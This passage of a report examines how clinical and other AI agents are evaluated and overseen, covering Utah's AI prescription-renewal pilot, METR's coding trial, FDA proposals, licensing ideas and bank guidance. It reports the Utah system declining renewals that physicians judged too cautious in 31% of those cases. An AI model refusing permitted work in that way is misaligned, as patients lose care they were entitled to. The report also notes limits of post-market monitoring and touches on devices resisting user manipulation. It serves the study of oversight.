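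Finally, B can restrict the agent to actions that staff can undo. For example, B could wait a day before telling the patient about a booking, so that a clerk has time to cancel it. The agent does not have to wait for anyone, so B can observe complete runs. But staff can rarely undo an action completely. A booking that a clerk cancels on Monday evening may already have kept another patient from taking the Tuesday slot.

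### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's programme with the company Doctronic combines several of these ideas. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the system as an autonomous AI agent that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions. A patient answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and the system either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. State and federal law would not normally allow an AI system to renew prescriptions autonomously. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

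The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system sends renewals itself, and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards.
3. Clinicians check only a random sample.

Accounts differ on how many cases each phase covers. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports advance review for the first 250 patients and review afterwards for the next 1,000. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies those numbers to each group of medicines separately, which would mean far more review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases.

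These numbers limit what the state can learn before it widens the system's autonomy. If physicians find no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 clean cases, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or about one renewal in 400. Counting cases separately for each group of medicines is the safer design, because a mistake with a blood pressure drug may be quite different from one with an antidepressant.

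Seven months after the start, the programme was still in its first phase, so the system had been given no further autonomy. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed them. Counting a recommendation as right if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%.

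The 91% is the better estimate. Only the disagreements went to a second physician, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, even though some of the renewals the first physician approved might also have failed a second review. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. It would help if physicians decided each case before seeing the system's answer, as the doctors in the later Ontario study of EHMRG had to.

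The system declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. A founder of Doctronic said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it did, the evidence from the first phase would only partly apply to the tuned system.

Agreement rates also leave out the requests that never reached a decision. Nonalgorithmic cites state data obtained by journalists, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about a quarter. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so the two figures must measure different things. Utah needs to know what happened to the other patients. The same question arose in the Thai clinics about patients whose photographs could not be graded.

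A physician who reviews a case sees the information the system gathered and may not notice a question it failed to ask. The American College of Physicians objects that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A renewal could look correct to both the system and the reviewer even though the patient needed an appointment.

Evidence about harm is also limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months Utah had received no reports of serious incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. But the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report only the harms it becomes aware of. Penda telephoned patients after their visits, and Utah could ask Doctronic to do the same.

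In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the concern about patients in the first phase, but the state won't be able to make this argument in the second. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

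### A software trial that became hard to repeat

METR, the organisation behind the time horizons described earlier, ran one of the most careful studies outside medicine. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source software projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used a coding tool that could edit files and run commands as well as give advice. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

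Users' opinions are a poor substitute for measurement. At Penda, every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey said it had improved their care, but the survey alone could not have shown whether it had.

The 19% figure describes early-2025 tools, so it is a poor basis for choosing a coding agent now. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks from the study for this reason. METR thought the tools were probably speeding developers up by then, but it could not reliably measure by how much because the tasks best suited to AI were missing.

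### Trials of a system that keeps changing

Critics of trials can point out that the model is out of date by the time the results appear. The second Penda trial stopped enrolling patients in July 2025 and was published on 26 June 2026, more than eleven months later, according to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and call their results a "temporal benchmark". It is also slightly unclear which version they tested, because they name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o but the first patients enrolled in April.

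One reply is that a trial can test a policy of use instead of a fixed model. Hospital B might write down this policy: use the vendor's newest dated version once it has passed the regression set, and go back to the old version if staff find more than a stated number of errors. It would then assign wards at random to work under the policy or without the agent. If several versions are in use during the trial, the measured effect is an average:

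effect of the policy = sum over versions of (share of patients treated under that version × effect of that version)

Suppose 60% of patients are treated under the first version, which cuts the share of missed tests by one percentage point, and the other 40% under a second version, which cuts it by three points. The policy's effect is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 points. Both groups of wards have to run side by side throughout, because if B compared the second version with wards from the previous year, it could mistake some other improvement for an effect of the update.

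The result can remain useful after both versions have been replaced, because B will choose the next one by the same rule. If the regression set reliably stops bad versions, past results are a fair guide to the next update, but two or three updates are not much evidence that it does. An average across versions can also hide a harmful one, so B should report each version separately. The numbers for each will be small, and even with more than 9,000 patients the second Penda trial could not settle the effect of a single tool.

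Penda changed its prompts and software during the first month of its first study. It had no written rule for those changes, so a reader cannot tell which later changes the results would cover.

If staff start refusing to work without the agent, as METR's developers did, B can compare two policies that both include it. Half the wards could receive each new version immediately, and the other half after a month of extra testing. B could then see whether the extra month prevents enough errors to justify the delay.

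## Proposals from regulators and professions for what should replace external validation

Hospital B has had to design its own tests so far, because no regulator has settled how to evaluate a system like its agent. Of the several proposals, the most detailed comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Some physicians and policy researchers would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. US bank regulators have left agents out of their guidance on models. Hardly anyone has tried these ideas on agents, so although they reflect what institutions consider workable, they are only weak evidence of which methods would succeed.

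### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices whose models produce new text, images or other content. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Formal rules may be years away. The agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to its main guidance only several years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

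The new paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, and opinions differed then too. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to approval, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*.

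The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, apparently none of them generative. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites one exception from December 2025, UpDoc, which combines a language model that handles the conversation with an underlying fixed protocol. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a stake in the outcome.

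The FDA is looking beyond its usual methods because requests to generative devices are open-ended. It normally expects a manufacturer to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but for these devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

### Sorting devices by risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts: it may give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a health professional's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. The FDA might ask for more evidence as either increases.

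Innolitics lists some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk, although the patient decides in both cases. A system that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is rated less risky than one that autonomously orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Sending every patient to the emergency department counts as harm, so a manufacturer can't make a device safe just by making it cautious.

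Hospital B's agent would move along the first axis as it gained permissions, even if its foundation model stayed the same. If it only lists missed tests, it gives information or perhaps directs an action. If it books tests that a nurse approves, it acts under supervision, and if it books them without approval, it acts alone. However, Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, so B's agent might fall outside the scheme.

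The public had until 19 October to comment, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 submissions. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the grid but objects that there is no consistent basis for placing a device on it, so two manufacturers could describe similar products differently. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, also fears that companies will design products to stay just inside a lower category.

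The first objection seems right, because "Four patients are overdue for a scan" could be read as information or as a direction to book four scans. The answer has little practical effect for now because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the grid sets no binding requirements for evidence.

### Ten competencies

Eglovitch reports that the FDA would evaluate the finished device with the settings it will have in use (the configured system, in this report's terms). A foundation model's benchmark scores would probably not be enough on their own. Payzun and colleagues take the same view of systems in banks.

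The evaluation before sale would have two parts. The FDA calls the first part benchmarking, which means testing the device outside patient care with well-defined, reusable tests. Innolitics reproduces the ten competencies the agency has in mind, in four groups:

- Safety: escalating urgent cases, staying within the intended use even when a user tries to manipulate the device, and expressing uncertainty where the evidence is uncertain.
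- Clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, gathering and analysing information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
- Generalisability: stable results when evaluators repeat runs or reword requests, and similar performance for different groups of patients.
- Agentic competence, for agents only: planning within safe limits, detecting tool errors, and stopping for a person's approval before any action that nobody can undo.

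Several of these match problems researchers have measured in agents. For example, Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request could lower accuracy, and the FDA would test for that. Unnecessary refusals count as failures, so a device could not pass by refusing every difficult request.

The main lesson from the sepsis models was that results vary from one hospital to another, and none of the ten competencies directly concerns this. A manufacturer could show that its device gives stable answers to reworded questions without connecting it to a second hospital's records. The second part of the evaluation might fill this gap, but only if the manufacturer ran it at several sites.

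The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" and wants manufacturers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate. Those tasks are close to the FDA's list, so much of the disagreement is about the name. But Raji and colleagues criticised benchmarks presented as measures of general abilities, and a certificate of "clinical competence" could similarly mislead buyers into thinking a device has a general ability when it has only passed tests for one use.

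The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of its foundation model. Innolitics reports that the FDA would apply the same rule to a model that grades answers. If hospital B's agent ran on one vendor's model, the grading model would have to come from another vendor. This would remove a conflict of interest, but clinicians would still have to check a sample of the model's grades.

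The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data. It asks whether outside organisations could keep test sets private and run some of the tests, much as NIST has begun to do.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The second part of the evaluation is clinical confirmation, which checks whether the device performs as intended in real or realistic care. Innolitics gives five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

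1. Retrospective evaluation: the manufacturer runs the device on stored inputs from real patients, and may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. Shadow deployment: silent running on current cases.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors play patients and interact with the device.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge the device's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing where it came from.
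5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That is realistic, because more than 9,000 patients were not enough to establish the effect of one tool in Nairobi.

The order suits devices that give advice better than agents that act. If hospital B's agent books scans, neither stored records nor a shadow deployment can show what happens after the first booking. Actors can help, because an actor can phone the hospital and refuse the appointment. They may also be more realistic than the simulated patients in the British experiment on medical advice, whose conversations with the models did not predict how real users would fare. Unlike many real patients, though, actors have learned which symptoms matter.

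A more rigorous study also doesn't always provide more information about transfer. A randomised trial in one hospital can show whether the device helps patients there. A retrospective evaluation in twenty hospitals is weaker evidence of benefit but much better evidence of how much accuracy varies between hospitals, and B needs to know both.

### What counts as good enough

A manufacturer has to set its pass mark before testing, but the FDA does not explain how to derive one. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on the FDA Law Blog, considers this the foundational question, which should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods. For an ordinary device, engineers first write down requirements, such as that a thermometer must be accurate to a tenth of a degree, and then base the test on them. A manufacturer whose device writes varied text, and may change after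 sale, has no such obvious starting point. Lenz adds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, the usual checks that a device meets its specification and its users' needs.

The FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

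Comparing a device with typical practice and judging it by reviewing physicians' standard can give opposite results. In the first Penda study, reviewing physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits where clinicians worked without AI Consult. A device that made such errors in 50% of visits would have beaten typical practice but done very badly by the reviewers' standard. The reviewers often disagreed, so the 57% is a rough estimate, but the gap between the two standards is large.

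Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks about a third comparison, between the device and the care a patient would get without it. Without the device, a patient might wait a long time for a specialist or get no care at all. The same device could then be acceptable at a remote clinic but not at a teaching hospital. That is reasonable, but it makes a single national pass mark hard to defend.

The FDA also wants advice on sample sizes. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an agent is at most a margin δ worse than clinicians, and both really get a share p of records right. If each works on a separate set of records, the number needed in each set is roughly:

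n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

With these two constants, an agent that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing, and one that is as good as the clinicians has an 80% chance. If p is 90%, n is about 1,240 for a margin of three percentage points and about 445 for a margin of five. The number would usually be smaller if the agent and the clinicians worked on the same records, but hospital B's 200 records would probably still be too few for the three-point margin.

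### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it closely once it is on the market. The monitoring could take three forms: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for drift in the inputs or the model. The FDA also asks whether another AI agent could do some of this work, and how to evaluate that agent.

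Innolitics urged the FDA to make this trade in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product on one population, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as versions and patients change. The argument is strong for faults that appear only in use, such as the slow answers in Penda's first month.

Monitoring after launch is weaker at catching rare, serious faults. Suppose a device handles 10,000 cases a month, makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000, and clinicians review a random 1% of cases. They would need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous error. That would take 30 months, by which time the device would have made about 300 such errors. A test on 3,000 similar cases before launch would give the same chance of finding the fault without exposing patients to it. Complaints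 might reveal the fault sooner, but only if someone connected the harm with the device.

Utah's first phase avoids this problem because a physician approves every renewal before it takes effect. Replacing testing with later monitoring is safer when staff can reverse an error or intercept it in time.

Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency may also need new powers to enforce the monitoring. However, it has taken a step in this direction with a pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts companies from needing authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

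### When the vendor changes the model

The FDA can already approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Covington traces the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

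These plans suit a sepsis model that its maker retrains every year on newer data. They are harder to write for an agent, because the vendor of the foundation model decides what changes and when. The manufacturer could still commit to a rule, such as moving to the vendor's next dated version only if the agent running on it finds at least 95% of the missed tests in a regression set and never opens a forbidden record. The FDA would then approve the rule for choosing versions, as in a trial of a policy of use. It is unclear how much a new version can differ before the old tests no longer cover its likely faults. The FDA asks for advice on modifications that a manufacturer can't fully specify in advance.

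Such a plan also fails if the manufacturer doesn't know that the model has changed. The FDA therefore asks what contracts and technical controls could reveal changes. In 2024 Innolitics proposed testing performance every night, which would detect a sudden drop by morning but could miss a change affecting only rare cases.

Another proposal is the voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The developer of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could, with permission, cite the file in their applications. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the model can affect when a device refuses a request or how it formats its output, but the device maker may have little access to information about the model. The file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures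 in healthcare, safety filters and commitments to give notice of updates.

A file would not authorise the model for any use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The file might be most useful for checking whether test data were really external. If it described the training data in enough detail, FDA reviewers could look for overlap with the manufacturer's test data. Hospital B could not do this check because the file would be confidential.

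The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. They may also break written commitments. Facchini found that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of withdrawing a model when their policies said six. A master file would need some consequence for breaking a commitment, which may be hard to impose under a voluntary scheme.

### Who should do the testing

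*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors told the FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is true of much of the evaluation. A developer can run thousands of test cases and may know what data the model was trained on, while a small hospital may not have enough cases to test a sepsis score.

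A developer doesn't know how hospital B's clerks respond to a list, and it can't test prompts that B writes later. One sensible way to divide responsibility would be to make the developer responsible for the device as supplied and for stating which settings a hospital may change. B would be responsible for its own changes and for testing the device locally. Any such division would have to include recurring local validation, and someone would have to pay small hospitals to do it.

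### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that AI tools could be licensed, as clinicians are. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, they argue that the FDA's framework for medical software doesn't fit generative models well. The FDA had used it to clear more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A licence could replace FDA clearance or add to it.

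Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026. The FDA's paper cites it and describes two recent studies, apparently including theirs, that propose combining training, licensing examinations, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

Clinical licensing involves other controls as well as an examination. New doctors work under supervision for years, a nurse practitioner may be allowed to do only some things, and a board can suspend either. These other controls transfer fairly well to software. A defined scope of practice would limit the requests an agent accepts, and supervised practice resembles the staged autonomy in Utah.

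The licensing examination is harder to transfer to models. It has a few hundred questions, but the licence covers thousands of situations. This works for people because we know which human abilities usually go together. A doctor who can explain why a drug is dangerous in kidney failure can almost certainly copy a patient's date of birth correctly, so no examiner tests that. A model may explain the danger correctly and still get the date wrong. Medscape's *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026) quotes an expert named McCoy, who uses the term "fragile frontier" for the way a model can do extremely well on one test and terribly on another.

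How much this matters depends on the correlation between examination scores and later performance. Suppose an agent scores two standard deviations above the average agent on an examination. If both measures follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, its expected performance on the wards is 2r standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) around that. The rank correlations that Bandel and colleagues found between pairs of agent benchmarks, 0.32 to 0.85, give an idea of the range:

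| Correlation | Expected performance on the wards | Chance of being below average there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.70 standard deviations above average | Under 0.1% |
| 0.32 | 0.64 standard deviations above average | About 25% |

An examination with the higher correlation would be very useful for choosing between agents, but with the lower one, a quarter of top scorers would be worse than average. The analogy therefore has some promise, but someone has to measure each examination's predictive validity for models, because its record with human candidates doesn't carry over. That takes time, and the hosted models that Facchini studied were available for nine to 21 months, whereas medical schools can follow graduates for decades.

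A doctor changes gradually after qualifying, whereas a new model version is close to being a new candidate for qualification. A doctor's blind spot affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice it, but every copy of a model has the same blind spot, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial by Rittenberg and colleagues, calls the proposal by Bressman and colleagues a "clever thought experiment" and raises two practical obstacles: deciding who is responsible for a licensed tool, and ensuring regulators have the expertise to oversee it. The first is serious because a licence works partly through the threat of losing it. That threat cannot deter software, so it has to apply to a company, a hospital or a supervising doctor. Regulators can also disagree, as in Utah, where the state kept its renewal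 programme running after most of its medical licensing board asked for a suspension.

Freyer and colleagues (2025) favour adaptive oversight in a *Nature Medicine* article that the FDA also cites. Regulators would rely less on a single approval and adjust their requirements as evidence from use comes in. This fits systems that keep changing, but it depends on the same monitoring as the FDA's proposed trade and would be just as slow to find rare errors. McCoy expects safeguards to accumulate piecemeal, some through malpractice lawsuits, which is probably the best forecast for the next few years.

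### Why US bank regulators left agents out

Banks have long had formal guidance on checking their models, but their regulators decided not to extend it to agents. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve revised their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) states that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside its scope. The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance as *SR 26-2* (2026).

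Under the exclusion, the guidance's method for assessing a model's risk does not formally apply to agents. Banks must still manage that risk, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that they should continue to rely on their broader risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. A bank that lets an agent approve loans is still answerable for them. The guidance would presumably still cover a conventional credit score that the agent consults, but not the agent's decision to consult it.

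The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, which also makes the legal difference between those models and agents smaller than it looks. The OCC says banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply, and expects the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Banks lack a common template for agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out agentic AI for themselves. Payzun and colleagues propose one approach, but no regulator has adopted it.

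When the agencies issued the guidance, they also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Their decision to wait is modest evidence that methods for validating predictive models don't transfer easily, because the agencies have long experience with these methods. It is equally possible that they expected any detailed rule to be out of date within a year.

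### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What evaluators would examine | Standard | When they would repeat it | Differences from predictive models that it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA benchmarking | The configured device, on up to ten competencies | Pass marks set in advance, with no method for choosing them | On a schedule and after changes | Open-ended requests, many steps, the effect of prompts |
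| FDA clinical confirmation | The device, or the device and clinician together, on real or acted cases | A clinician panel, a median clinician or care without the device | Not settled | Lack of a recorded right answer |
| FDA monitoring after sale | Samples of real cases, and signs of drift | Thresholds set in advance | Periodically and after changes | Vendor changes, open-ended requests |
| Predetermined change control plan | Each planned change | Tests the FDA has authorised | At each planned change | Vendor and prompt changes, if the manufacturer can foresee them |
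| Voluntary master file | Information about the foundation model | None | When the developer updates the file | Vendor changes, in part |
| Licensing | The AI tool, through examination and supervised practice | A standard modelled on clinicians' | At periodic re-evaluation | Open-ended requests, lack of a recorded right answer |
| Adaptive oversight | The agent in use | Requirements that regulators revise | As evidence arrives | Vendor changes |
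| Bank guidance | Nothing specified for agents | The bank's own | When the bank decides | None |

Prompt changes are the least settled of these differences, because the proposals mostly assume that one company controls the whole configuration. If forty hospitals each add a page of local rules to the same agent, the manufacturer's one approved device becomes forty differently configured systems. The FDA could limit what hospitals may edit, or require each hospital to run a short local test after every edit. Limiting edits would stop hospital B from adding its own abbreviations, which may be the change that makes the agent useful there.
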